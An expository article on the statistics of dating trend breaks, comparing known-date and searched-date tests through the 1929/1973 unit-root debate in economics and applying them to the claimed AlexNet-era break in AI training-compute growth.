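# Dating AI Trend Breaks to Landmark Events: AlexNet, AlphaGo and Reasoning Models

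## What a trend break is, and why it matters when the date was chosen

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, as opposed to the scatter of individual points around it. Economists have argued for decades about how to find such breaks in output, prices and employment. In writing about artificial intelligence, breaks mostly appear in charts that plot some measure of progress on a logarithmic scale against time, with two straight lines drawn through the points and a famous system where the lines meet. The system may be AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2015–16, or o1, a model that OpenAI trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering and released in September 2024.

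The analyst who picked that meeting point had usually already seen the data. The classic test for a break assumes that the analyst fixed the date without looking at the series. If the analyst looked first, the same test result is much weaker evidence, and in simple cases we can calculate how much weaker.

### Straight lines on a log scale

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Write it as y = A·2^(bt), with t in years. It doubles b times a year, so its doubling time (the time it takes to double) is 1/b years. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

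log₂ y = a + b·t, with a = log₂ A,

which is a straight line with slope b. Something that doubles every six months has a slope of 2. Each doubling takes up the same height on the chart, whether the quantity goes from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million, and so a bend in the line means that the growth rate changed. (On an ordinary scale every exponential curve seems to take off somewhere, and where it seems to do so depends mostly on how far up the axis runs.)

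Now let T be the break date, let D be 0 up to T and 1 afterwards, and let e be the scatter. One equation covers the cases that matter here:

log₂ y = a + b·t + d·D + c·(t − T)·D + e

In a level shift, only d is nonzero, so the series jumps by d doublings and then grows at its old rate. In a slope change, c is nonzero, and the series grows at the rate b + c from then on. An analyst who leaves both d and c free fits two separate lines, which may leave a gap at T. A hinge fit sets d to zero, which forces the lines to meet at T.

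The choice of form can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a series has long doubled once a year, jumps overnight by a factor of four, and then goes back to doubling once a year. An analyst with two years of data after the jump keeps the earlier line fixed and fits a hinge, which allows a change in slope but no jump. The new line rises at 2.5 doublings a year, so the doubling time appears to have dropped from twelve months to about five, although the growth rate never changed. Two years later, the extended line is too high by a factor of 16.

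### Testing a date fixed in advance

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published the classic test for a break at a known date. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lectures for economists, describes the test roughly as follows.

1. Fit one model without a break to the whole series, and add up the squared distances between the points and the fit. Call the sum SSE.
2. Fit the model again with a break at T, and add up the squared distances again. Call this sum SSE(T). It cannot be larger than SSE, because the extra terms can only bring the fit closer to the points.
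3. Compute F = [(SSE − SSE(T)) / k] / [SSE(T) / (n − m)], where n is the number of observations, m is the number of coefficients in the model with the break, and k is the number of coefficients that the break adds.
4. Compare the answer with what chance alone would produce. If there was no break, and there are plenty of observations on both sides of T, then k times F approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom.

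With one added coefficient, the F statistic exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value, by chance alone in 5% of cases. Econometricians call this one restriction because the no-break model restricts that coefficient to zero. In an invented example, a series without a trend has 43 observations, and the sum of squares is 12 without a break and 10 with a jump in the average at T. The model with the jump has two coefficients, so F is 2 divided by 10/41, or 8.2. An analyst who had fixed T in advance could report a break with some confidence.

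Even then, the result is better evidence that something changed than that it changed at T. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant statistic at a known date may reflect a change at some other date. Their example of a known-date question comes from Clarida, Galí and Gertler, who asked whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. Suppose the average of a quarterly series steps up after the 20th of 40 readings, but the analyst tests for a step after the 24th, a year late. The earlier group now holds 20 low readings and 4 high ones, so the gap between the two averages is still five sixths of the true step, which is often enough for the test to find a significant change.

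### What a search costs

Suppose next that the analyst tries several dates and reports the best one. If the m tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.95^m, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^m. That is 23% for five dates, 40% for ten, and 64% for twenty.

Real candidate dates are not independent. Tests at March and April split the data into almost the same two groups, so they nearly always agree. A dozen neighbouring months therefore amount to far fewer than a dozen independent tests, and the formula gives an upper bound when m is the number of dates. The crude remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Boldea and Hall recommend it for a common procedure that tests for up to five breaks in turn, with each test using the 1% level.

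That remedy is too strict for a search over every month of a long series, because results at neighbouring dates are correlated. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace a better answer to Richard Quandt, who suggested in 1960 that the analyst compute a likelihood-ratio statistic at every possible date and keep the largest. (The likelihood ratio compares how well the model fits the data with and without a break, and here it serves much the same purpose as F.) But the largest of many chi-square values does not itself follow a chi-square distribution. The search picks the date where random scatter looks most like a break, so the maximum tends to be high even when there was no break. Donald Andrews published a general treatment in 1993, with a table of critical values for the maximum. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, listed tests for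 a break of unknown timing among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

The search cannot run to the very ends of the series, because a line through two or three points will fit almost anything. The usual rule is to leave out the first and last 15% of the observations, which econometricians call trimming. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a three-page correction to the 1993 paper of the same name, puts the 5% critical value for one restriction and 15% trimming at 8.68. The correction also lists values for narrower and wider searches:

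| Part of the sample searched | 5% critical value, one restriction |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 2% | 4.60 |
| Middle 10% | 5.65 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

(The 3.84 is the exact chi-square value. Andrews's simulations give 3.79 for that case, which is a fair indication of how precise the rest of the column is.)

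The invented series above has a statistic of 8.2, which is well above the 3.84 threshold for a date chosen in advance but below the 8.68 threshold for a date found by searching. The data and the candidate break are the same in both cases, and only the way the date was chosen differs. An analyst who searches the middle 70% of a series and still uses 3.84 will report breaks in well over a tenth of series that have none, because Andrews's 10% critical value for that search is 7.12.

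Even a short search raises the threshold substantially. In a ten-year series, the middle tenth is a single year. An analyst who looks for the best fit within it, moving the date up to six months either way, needs a test statistic of 5.65, instead of the 3.84 that is enough for a fixed date. For the full search, the threshold is 8.68. At one fixed date, a statistic at least that high has a probability of about 0.3%, so a search over hundreds of dates carries about the same 5% risk of a false alarm as sixteen independent tests at that threshold.

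In 2003 Andrews corrected an error that the economist Richard Zeckhauser had noticed in the critical values for breaks with eight restrictions. The values were too small, so tests that used them at a nominal 5% level gave false alarms in 8.4% of cases. For the other numbers of restrictions, Andrews reran the simulations with 100,000 repetitions instead of 10,000, which made the values more accurate.

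The same problem arises when a person searches for the break by eye instead of with a computer. Someone might look at a chart, notice that it bends around 2012, remember what happened that year and then run a single Chow test at that date. They have formally run only one test, but they chose the date after looking at every date on the chart, so 3.84 is the wrong critical value to use.

### Other tables for trending data

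Andrews's 1993 critical values do not cover series with a trend, such as measures of AI progress. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the tests to trending series. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, tabulated values for a linear trend. With 15% trimming, the 5% critical value is 12.80 for a single break that may change both the intercept and the slope. For two restrictions, the value is 11.72 in Andrews's table, which assumes no trend, and the chi-square value is 5.99 if the date was fixed in advance.

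None of these critical values is right for a hinge fit, in which only the slope may change and the lines must meet. Kurozumi notes that when some of the trend terms stay fixed across the break, the analyst has to work out new critical values. The hinge fit is the most popular way to draw a break in AI progress, but the standard tables have no value for it. An analyst who uses 8.68 is guessing, though the guess is probably not far off.

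In some trending series a shock fades and the series returns to its line, while in others, such as a random walk, each shock permanently shifts later points. The second kind can appear to bend even when there is no break. Casini and Perron describe several tests that keep roughly the right error rate for both kinds of series. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's values do poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the size of the scatter varies over time.

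The tables assume a long series as well. Hansen gives an example from a model for forecasting US GDP, with about 200 quarterly observations from 1960 to 2011 and seven coefficients that might change. The largest statistic over all dates was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72, giving a p-value of 0.008. He then ran a bootstrap, simulating many series that had no break but had the same explanatory variables and similar scatter. When he searched each one in the same way, the maximum reached 27 in 10.6% of them, so the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Boldea and Hall advise always taking critical values from a bootstrap, even where tables exist.

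### How precise a searched date is

Even when a search finds a real break, the date remains uncertain, and the degree of uncertainty depends on the size of the break. In one of Hansen's two GDP examples, a forecasting relationship with only weak evidence of any break, the best-fitting date is the last quarter of 1980. Jushan Bai's widely used method gives a 90% interval from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. A more cautious method by Elliott and Müller gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which covers more than half of the sample and excludes the best-fitting date.

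The variability of GDP is a much clearer case. It fell sharply in the early 1980s, a change that economists call the Great Moderation and one of the best-known breaks in macroeconomics. The best-fitting date is in the second half of 1983. Bai's method gives a confidence interval only two quarters wide, while Elliott and Müller's gives one of about thirteen years, from late 1980 to late 1993. According to Casini and Perron, Bai's intervals contain the true date less often than they should when breaks are small. Elliott and Müller's have the most accurate coverage, meaning they come closest to containing the true date as often as they should, but they can span the whole sample even when the break is very large. No method gives intervals that are both reliable and narrow in all cases.

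All of this assumes a single break. If a series without a trend has two breaks, a search for one will tend to find one of the true dates. Casini and Perron note that this does not hold for breaks in a linear trend, so the best single date on a trending chart may be neither of the true dates.

### Landmarks near a break

How a break date was chosen determines how to test it fairly. The ordinary Chow test is appropriate for a prespecified date, meaning one the analyst fixed before seeing the data used to test it. A searched date, chosen as the best-fitting of many, needs Andrews's critical values or their equivalents for trends.

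A landmark date, which comes from a memorable release or event, falls between these two. It is awkward to test because nobody listed the other events that would have served just as well. If the analyst had listed five landmarks beforehand and committed to testing only those, a Bonferroni correction would put the critical value for one restriction at about 6.6. Without the list, the right critical value could be anywhere from 3.84 to 8.68, and a reader cannot tell where in that range it lies.

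A break can also be independently dated, meaning that its date comes from a separate measurement of the supposed cause. Suppose benchmark scores seem to accelerate, and someone suspects a new training method. If spending records show when laboratories began to use the method on a large scale, those records supply the date. Even if the analyst had already seen the benchmark chart, the date is independent because it would have been the same had the chart bent somewhere else or not at all.

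It is tempting to treat a landmark close to a searched date as that kind of confirmation: the computer chose a month, and a famous model came out in that very quarter. How impressive this is depends on how many famous models there are. For an illustration, let landmarks arrive at random, k times a year on average. A window that reaches t years to either side of a given date is 2t years long and contains 2kt landmarks on average. The chance that it contains none is exp(−2kt), so a date picked at random lies within t years of a landmark with probability

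1 − exp(−2kt).

If four landmarks a year occur at random times, a randomly chosen date has an 86% chance of falling within three months of one. Real releases tend to cluster, which leaves longer gaps and lowers the chance somewhat.

Suppose also that a landmark that caused a break would always fall inside the window. Then a match is certain if the causal story is true and 86% likely if it is false. A reader who gave the causal story a 50% chance should raise that to about 54% after seeing a match. Finding a landmark near a break is weak evidence that it caused the break, because a match was likely either way.

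A shorter list of landmarks makes a chance match less likely. With one landmark every two years, a random date has a 22% chance of falling within three months of one, and the same reader should go from 50% to about 82% confidence. But the list has to be written before the search begins, and the window has to be as wide as the uncertainty about the break's date. Bai's interval for the GDP forecasting model reached about a year and a half in each direction. With a window that wide and one landmark a year, a random date has a 95% chance of a match.

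### Frontier series

Many charts of AI progress show only a frontier series, made up of models that beat every earlier model on release. This is a sensible way to show how far the best systems have come, but it makes the tests above harder to use.

A frontier series is short because few models set records. If there were no progress and models' scores simply scattered around a fixed average, the hundredth model would have one chance in a hundred of being the best so far, and the expected number of record-setters among the first hundred would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about five. Real progress produces more records, but still far fewer than there are models. In a frontier series of twenty models, 15% trimming allows a break with only three points on one side. Hansen's bootstrap overturned a p-value of 0.008 in a series about ten times as long.

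The data points are also unevenly spaced in time. When an analyst fits two separate lines, the fit depends only on which models fall on each side of the break. If five months pass between one frontier model and the next, every break date in those five months gives exactly the same fit, so the analyst cannot use the data to choose between them.

Each point also depends on the one before it, because a model enters the series only if it beats the earlier record. If the trend is one doubling a year and a model lands a full doubling above it, through luck or an unusually large budget, no model that is merely on trend can enter the series for about a year. The chart then shows a jump followed by a gap, with the scatter all on one side, whereas the Chow test assumes that scatter falls evenly above and below the line. Some charts fill such gaps by repeating the record each month, which makes the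 problem worse because a single measurement that stands for a year is counted as twelve observations. A fair bootstrap would also have to reproduce the selection by simulating all the models on a single unbroken trend, keeping only the record-setters, and running the same search on them.

Breaks at the newest end of a series need a separate test because trimming excludes them. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers cases where very few observations, perhaps only one, follow the possible change. As Hansen explains the method, the analyst measures how badly the last few points fit, does the same for every earlier stretch of equal length, and takes as the p-value the share of earlier stretches that fit at least as badly. With fifteen earlier models and one new one, a single earlier model that fits at least as badly gives a p-value of 1/15, or nearly 7%, so the result is significant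 at the 5% level only if the new model fits worse than all fifteen.

A break date is also more likely to fall near a landmark by coincidence in a frontier series than on most charts, where a random date could miss every landmark. Each point in a frontier series is the release of a model that beat all earlier ones, and people very often remember those releases. When the analyst fits two separate lines, the later one has to begin at one of these models. A search for a break will therefore nearly always find a date near the release of a well-known system, whether or not that system had anything to do with the change.

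## An earlier dispute in economics: the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock

Around 1990, economists had a similar dispute over two landmark dates, the stock-market crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973, when Arab producers cut exports and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within a few months. One side took both dates from history and tested them as if they had been chosen without looking at the data, and the other side objected that everyone had already seen the data.

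The argument began with the question of whether output returns to its earlier path after a recession or keeps growing from the lower level permanently.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Let y(t) be the logarithm of output in year t, and let e(t) be that year's shock. A simple model is

y(t) = μ + β·t + α·y(t − 1) + e(t)

where α determines how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. If α is 0.8, a shock that lowers output by 10% leaves it only about 3% below trend five years later, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. If α is 1, output stays 10% lower forever. (In that case β is zero, and μ supplies the steady growth.) Economists say that a series with α equal to 1 has a unit root, and a random walk is the simplest example. A series with α below 1 is trend-stationary, which means that shocks push it off its trend line but it comes back.

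The standard test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, starts by assuming that α is 1. The analyst estimates α − 1 and divides the estimate by its standard error. A strongly negative result is evidence that shocks fade. When α is 1, this ratio does not follow the usual bell curve, so the 5% critical value for a series with a trend is −3.41, rather than the −1.64 used in an ordinary one-sided test.

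In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser ran tests of this kind on 14 long annual US series ending in 1970. They could reject the unit root for only one, the unemployment rate. According to Byrne and Perman's survey of the dispute, *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (2006), many researchers then concluded that shocks to macroeconomic series were normally permanent. That conclusion was less certain than it seemed, because these tests often fail to reject a unit root even when a series doesn't have one.

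### How one break can imitate a unit root

Suppose a series always returns quickly to its trend, but the trend itself dropped once, in 1929. If a single straight line is fitted to the whole series, the points will be above the line for years before the crash and below it for years afterwards. In the regression, these long runs look like shocks that did not fade, and they push the estimate of α towards 1. A single change in slope has the same effect.

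Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard test cannot reject the unit root when a series is stationary around a broken trend, even with unlimited data. In his simulations of such series, the test hardly ever correctly rejected the unit root when the break was large.

His remedy was to include one break per series in the model, in one of three forms: a level shift (his "crash" model), a slope change fitted as a hinge (his "changing growth" model), or a level shift and a slope change together. He included the break under both hypotheses, so the test compared a unit-root series with a break against a trend-stationary series with a break. He used the 1929 crash as the break in the Nelson-Plosser data, and a change in slope after 1973 in a separate series of postwar quarterly US output.

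Perron rejected a unit root in 10 of the 13 series where Nelson and Plosser had found one. The exceptions were consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money (how often a dollar changes hands in a year). He concluded that the fluctuations in most series were temporary and that only two shocks, those of 1929 and 1973, had lasting effects.

The 1929 crash had much more support than the 1973 oil shock. The Nelson-Plosser series end in 1970, so all ten rejections concern the crash, and the evidence for 1973 came only from the quarterly output series.

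### What happened when others searched for the date

Christiano (1992), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, objected that economists choose a break date after examining the data, but the usual p-values are valid only if the date is chosen beforehand. He simulated data with no break to see how large the largest of many test statistics tends to be. By that standard, the evidence for a break in postwar US output was too weak to reject an unbroken trend.

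Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, found his argument persuasive. They pointed out that a break around the first oil shock seems plausible because economists already know that slower growth followed, and they extended the point to historical evidence in general. DeLong and Summers had split US output into periods before the Depression and after the Second World War, and Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock thought that those dates, like Perron's, probably depended on the data.

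Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, reran Perron's tests with searched dates. Their procedure works like this:

1. Take a possible break date and fit Perron's model with the break there.
2. Compute the test statistic for a unit root.
3. Repeat for every other date in the permitted range.
4. Keep the most negative statistic, and compare it with critical values for the most negative of many.

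Step 4 changes the thresholds considerably. These are the large-sample 5% values:

| Form of the break | Date treated as known (Perron) | Searched date (Zivot and Andrews) |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | −3.68 to −3.80 | −4.80 |
| Slope change | −3.65 to −3.96 | −4.42 |
| Both | −3.75 to −4.24 | −5.08 |

Perron's column has ranges because his values vary with the position of the break in the sample. A level-shift test with a statistic of −4.2 comfortably rejects the unit root if the analyst knew the break date in advance, but falls well short of rejecting it if the analyst searched the data for the date.

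With their large-sample critical values, Zivot and Andrews rejected the unit root for 6 of the 13 series, compared with Perron's 10. When they simulated critical values suited to series this short, they rejected it for only 3: real output, nominal output and industrial production. The drop from 10 to 3 overstates the effect of searching for the break date. Perron also used large-sample values, so the fair comparison is 10 against 6, and the further fall to 3 has a lot to do with the short series.

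The answer also depended on how many breaks the analyst allowed. In 1997, Lumsdaine and Papell searched for two breaks in each of the 13 series and rejected the unit root for 5 of them, as Byrne and Perman report. The number of breaks has no obvious limit, because a random walk is a series whose level shifts in every period. A trend-stationary model with enough breaks can therefore approximate a random walk as closely as the analyst likes.

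Banerjee and his co-authors tested postwar output in seven industrial countries, treating the break date as unknown. They rejected the unit root in favour of a shifted trend only for Japan. The United States was among the countries where they could not reject the unit root. In three of the seven, though, output looked as if it had a unit root and an average growth rate that fell in the early 1970s.

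That last result separates two of Perron's claims, that growth slowed after 1973 and that the effects of ordinary recessions fade. Growth can slow even if every recession has a permanent effect on output, so evidence against the second claim does not refute the first. Christiano challenged the first claim directly and, for US output, found the evidence for it insufficient.

### The case for using history

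Perron's critics were right about the critical values for a break date found by searching the data, but it is less clear that Perron had searched. The American economy did not cause the war in the Middle East that led to the embargo. A historian who had read the newspapers of the period but had never seen a chart of US output would still date the oil shock to October 1973. Nobody chose that month by trying hundreds of others and keeping the best, so critical values that correct for such a search are too strict.

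Besides dating the two events, Perron moved them out of the random part of the model and into the trend so that he could test whether the remaining fluctuations fade. A model with random shocks assumes that each shock is drawn from the same distribution, and there is little reason to think of the Great Crash as an unusually unlucky draw from the process that produces an ordinary bad year.

Ignoring a known break date moves the threshold from −3.8 to −4.8, so the test misses more series that really are trend-stationary. Zivot and Andrews could not reject a unit root in seven series with this stricter test, but that does not show that those series have one.

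The case for imposing a break date is sometimes overwhelming. Byrne and Perman advise doing so whenever the date is known, and cite German unification, an example from a study of monetary policy. German statistics jump at unification because they begin to cover a larger country. An analyst can get the date from the statistical office's notes and would expect a level shift before looking at the data.

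Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, objected that Zivot and Andrews's searched-date test allowed for a break only if the series was stationary, not if it had a unit root. When a series has both a unit root and a break in its trend, the test may therefore reject the unit root and lead the analyst to conclude, wrongly, that shocks fade. The criticism is fair, and it casts doubt on the three of Perron's original rejections that survived the test, but it does not restore the other seven.

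A fixed date carries an equivalent danger if it is wrong. In *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, Kim, Leybourne and Newbold studied what happens when the analyst of a unit-root series puts a break in the wrong place or misses a second one. False rejections then occur for a wider range of true break dates than if the analyst had ignored breaks. Knowing when an event happened is therefore not quite enough, because the series must also have broken at that time.

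### Perron's own searches

Perron (1997), in *Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables*, later returned to the 1929 and 1973 breaks, this time treating both dates as unknown. He compared several ways of choosing them and confirmed most of his earlier rejections. His results contrast with those of Zivot and Andrews, even though they searched the same kind of data for the same kind of break. The difference may be partly due to how each study chose the number of past changes in the series to include in its regressions. Perron discussed at length how the rule for choosing that number affects the critical values. The number of rejections that survive a search depends on details of this sort, as well as on the search itself.

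The 2007 work with Carrion-i-Silvestre and Kim showed how to recover some of the statistical power lost by searching for a break date. The analyst first checks whether the trend broke and estimates the date. If the break is large, the estimate is precise enough to treat the date as known, so the unit-root test can use known-date critical values again.

The lower threshold helps an analyst test whether shocks fade (the unit root question) in a series that has a break. It does not make the break itself any easier to establish. An analyst who wants to show that a trend bent at all, which is usually the aim with a chart of AI progress, still has to correct for having searched for the break date.

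### Labour productivity and the popular date

Economists also usually date a slowdown in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to 1973. In his 2001 article, Hansen demonstrated the newer methods on productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. The data, which Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity* describes, give the monthly growth of industrial production relative to labour hours from March 1947 to April 2001. The series has 650 observations, about ten times as many as the annual series in the Nelson-Plosser data.

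Hansen thought that an ordinary Chow test at 1973 would mislead, because economists had chosen that date after seeing productivity growth fall. When he searched for break dates instead, he found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of others in the 1960s and the early 1980s. The year 1973 falls in none of these periods and is almost two decades before the best-supported one. The method behind such intervals tends to make them too narrow, a problem that Eo and Morley (2015) set out to fix, but the gap is far larger than any plausible error in the interval.

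Hansen's series can't rule out a slowdown in the 1970s, because it covers only one part of manufacturing and the usual story is about the whole economy. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, which covers output per hour more broadly and lets its growth rate drift over time, dates the American slowdown to the start of the 1970s and the recovery to the mid-1990s. In the eurozone, the marked slowdown begins only around 1980. These dates don't fit well with the embargo as the cause, because the American slowdown began somewhat before it and the European one began years after it, even though European economies depended heavily on imported oil.

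Break dates also change when statisticians revise the data. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about a possible slowdown after 1990 varied considerably from one year to the next, both because of revisions and because each year added observations after the supposed break.

### When an event is outside the series

By the late 1990s the statistical part of the dispute was largely over. Perron was treating his break dates as unknown, and no one defended using known-date critical values for a date that came from a search. The remaining question was which dates come from a search, and the answer depends on what makes an event external.

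Perron's defence works best if "external" means that the series did not cause the event. The 1973 oil shock fits that definition well, but the 1929 crash fits it much less well. One of the Nelson-Plosser series is an index of stock prices, and the crash was a fall in that index. The crash is less obviously internal to output and employment, but share prices respond to what investors expect the economy to do, so it is hard to treat 1929 as an event that came from outside the economy.

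Even when an event is completely external, the choice of that event can depend on the data. The price of oil, the supposed cause, is measured separately from output, so it can be used to date the 1973 shock independently. But oil prices also rose steeply in 1979–80 and collapsed in 1986. An analyst who had only the oil-price record, and who believed that expensive oil permanently lowers the growth rate, would have predicted a second slowdown and perhaps a recovery. Choosing 1973 and leaving out the others requires either an argument about why that shock was different or a look at the output series.

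Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, argue that standard economic theory predicts large but temporary effects from wars and depressions. Tests against a broken trend assume that such events change the economy permanently. An economist could therefore accept that the date of the Depression is known from history and still object to modeling the Depression as a permanent level shift. On this view, the usual tests misclassify a long temporary disturbance as a change in trend.

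Timing can be vague even when the cause and the type of change are right. Some later tests, which Byrne and Perman describe, let a level shift build up gradually. From the break date T onwards, the share of the shift that has taken place by period t is

1 − exp(−θ·(t − T + 1)),

where θ sets the speed. With quarterly data and θ equal to 0.1, only a third of the shift has happened by the fourth quarter, and it takes seven quarters to reach half. A search for a sudden jump in such a series would tend to find a date well after the event. A gap between the event and the searched date is therefore not fatal to the causal story, provided that someone stated the expected delay beforehand. If the delay is open, an analyst can attach almost any break to some earlier event.

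Economists never agreed on how much stricter a test for a trend break should be when it uses a date like October 1973. It need not be as strict as a test that searches the output data for a break, because the date comes from another source. But it should be somewhat stricter than a test whose date was fixed in advance, because economists picked the oil shock from several possible causes after seeing output slow down, and nobody had listed beforehand which causes they would accept.

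## AlexNet, GPUs and the rise in training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system, rose slowly for half a century and then steeply. The popular date for the change is September 2012, when AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest in image recognition. Economists could date the 1973 oil shock from newspapers, without looking at US output. AlexNet is harder to treat as an outside event because its own training compute is one of the data points in the trend.

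The usual explanation for the rise in training compute is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations at once. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs. If researchers learned from AlexNet that GPUs could train large neural networks, training compute should have started to grow faster at about that time.

### OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that training compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, and that it had doubled every 3.4 months. Those two systems alone give nearly the same doubling time, because a 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings and they are 61 months apart.

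To get onto the chart, a system had to be relatively well known, to have used a lot of compute for its time, and to come with enough published detail for an estimate. Only about 15 systems appear. Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute in two ways, and AlexNet shows how well they agree:

1. Count the operations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network. That comes to a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
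2. Work from the hardware. Two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, ran for about five and a half days. At an assumed 33% of full speed, they did about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Including only results that used a lot of compute had a large effect on the slope. An appendix to the post lists important results that used very little compute, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer, from June 2017, needed about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet and about a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. On a line from AlexNet to the Transformer, compute doubles about every 14 months.

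The 2018 chart had no break because it contained nothing older than AlexNet. The break appeared in November 2019, when Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum with ten older results, going back to the perceptron of 1959. They found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012 and kept the 3.4-month doubling time for the period after that. The break therefore falls exactly where the two rounds of data collection meet. The older estimates are also much rougher, since OpenAI aimed for the right order of magnitude before 2012 and for an error of no more than a factor of two or three afterwards. The addendum doesn't compare 2012 with any other possible break date.

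### A landmark at each end

Starting the series with a landmark has little effect on the slope of the trend line here, even if that point is unusual. With 15 evenly spaced systems, halving the compute estimate for the first one would shorten the doubling time from 3.4 months to about 3.3.

The choice of window matters more. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on a larger dataset, with 31 systems from the same window, September 2012 to December 2017. It found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extending the window to February 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months, which is within that interval, so the five-year window was too short to tell the two rates apart.

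They also fitted the years after December 2017 separately and got a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the trend is steeper in each half of the period than over the whole. This is possible because the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at a twentieth of that. A few very large training runs near the cut, most of them for playing Go, pull up the end of the first line.

AlexNet, by contrast, slightly lowers the growth rate of the trend that people named after it. It used about six times as much compute as the 2012–2022 trend line predicts for its date, and about fifty times as much as the 2012–2017 line predicts, and a high first point makes a trend line flatter. The fast growth comes from the later models.

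### A break at 2010, or at 2012

Sevilla and colleagues had a much larger dataset than OpenAI, with 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to include a learning component, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance through more than a thousand citations or historical importance. They used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, because these had had little time to collect citations.

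They put the break at 2010. Before it, compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29. After it, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.3 to 9. (The second figure leaves out a group of very large runs from late 2015 onwards, which the paper assigns to an era of their own.)

The paper does not run the tests designed for a break date chosen by searching the data, but they would hardly matter here. At the old rate, compute would have grown about 110-fold in the twelve years after 2010. The later trend line ends nearly three million times higher than that projection. Growth clearly sped up at some point, but it is still unclear when.

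On that point the data have little to offer. Sevilla and colleagues write that it is unclear when the new era starts and that they see no noticeable discontinuity. They also report the fits with the break at 2012, this time including the very large runs:

| Break placed at | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | End of earlier line | Start of later line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 systems) | 5.6 months (98 systems) | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
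| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 systems) | 5.7 months (91 systems) | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Moving the break by two years shifts only seven systems from one side to the other, and the slopes barely change. The paper presents this as support for its result. It does support the estimate of how fast compute grew, but it doesn't help show when the growth began, because both dates give nearly the same slopes. To choose between the dates, an analyst would have to compare the sums of squares for the two fits, which the paper does not report.

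The last two columns contain a hint that the bend came before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues fitted two separate lines for each break date. The later line starts at about five times the level where the earlier one ends if the break is at 2010, and about thirty times if it is at 2012. The gap would widen like this if the bend had come before both dates. Extended backwards, the lines in each pair cross around the middle of 2008, or in 2009 without the very large runs.

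This rough calculation uses figures with one significant digit, and it gives the point where the lines cross rather than a fitted break date with an uncertainty interval. The earlier line is also based on only 19 systems over 58 years. Still, every version of the calculation puts the crossing before 2010, and AlexNet came after that.

### How Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010

The 2010 start date for deep learning is based on the history of the field, not on the compute data. Deep learning is commonly said to have begun with AlexNet, but an appendix argues that AlexNet's main features were older. Networks at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, and networks roughly as deep since 2010. Researchers had already been training networks on GPUs for years. Earlier deep networks had also beaten their rivals by wide margins on handwriting, language and traffic-sign tasks.

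The appendix makes a separate argument based on speech recognition. Between a 2009 workshop and early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, the main view in that field became that deep networks would bring major advances. Four of the leading laboratories published this as their shared view in 2012.

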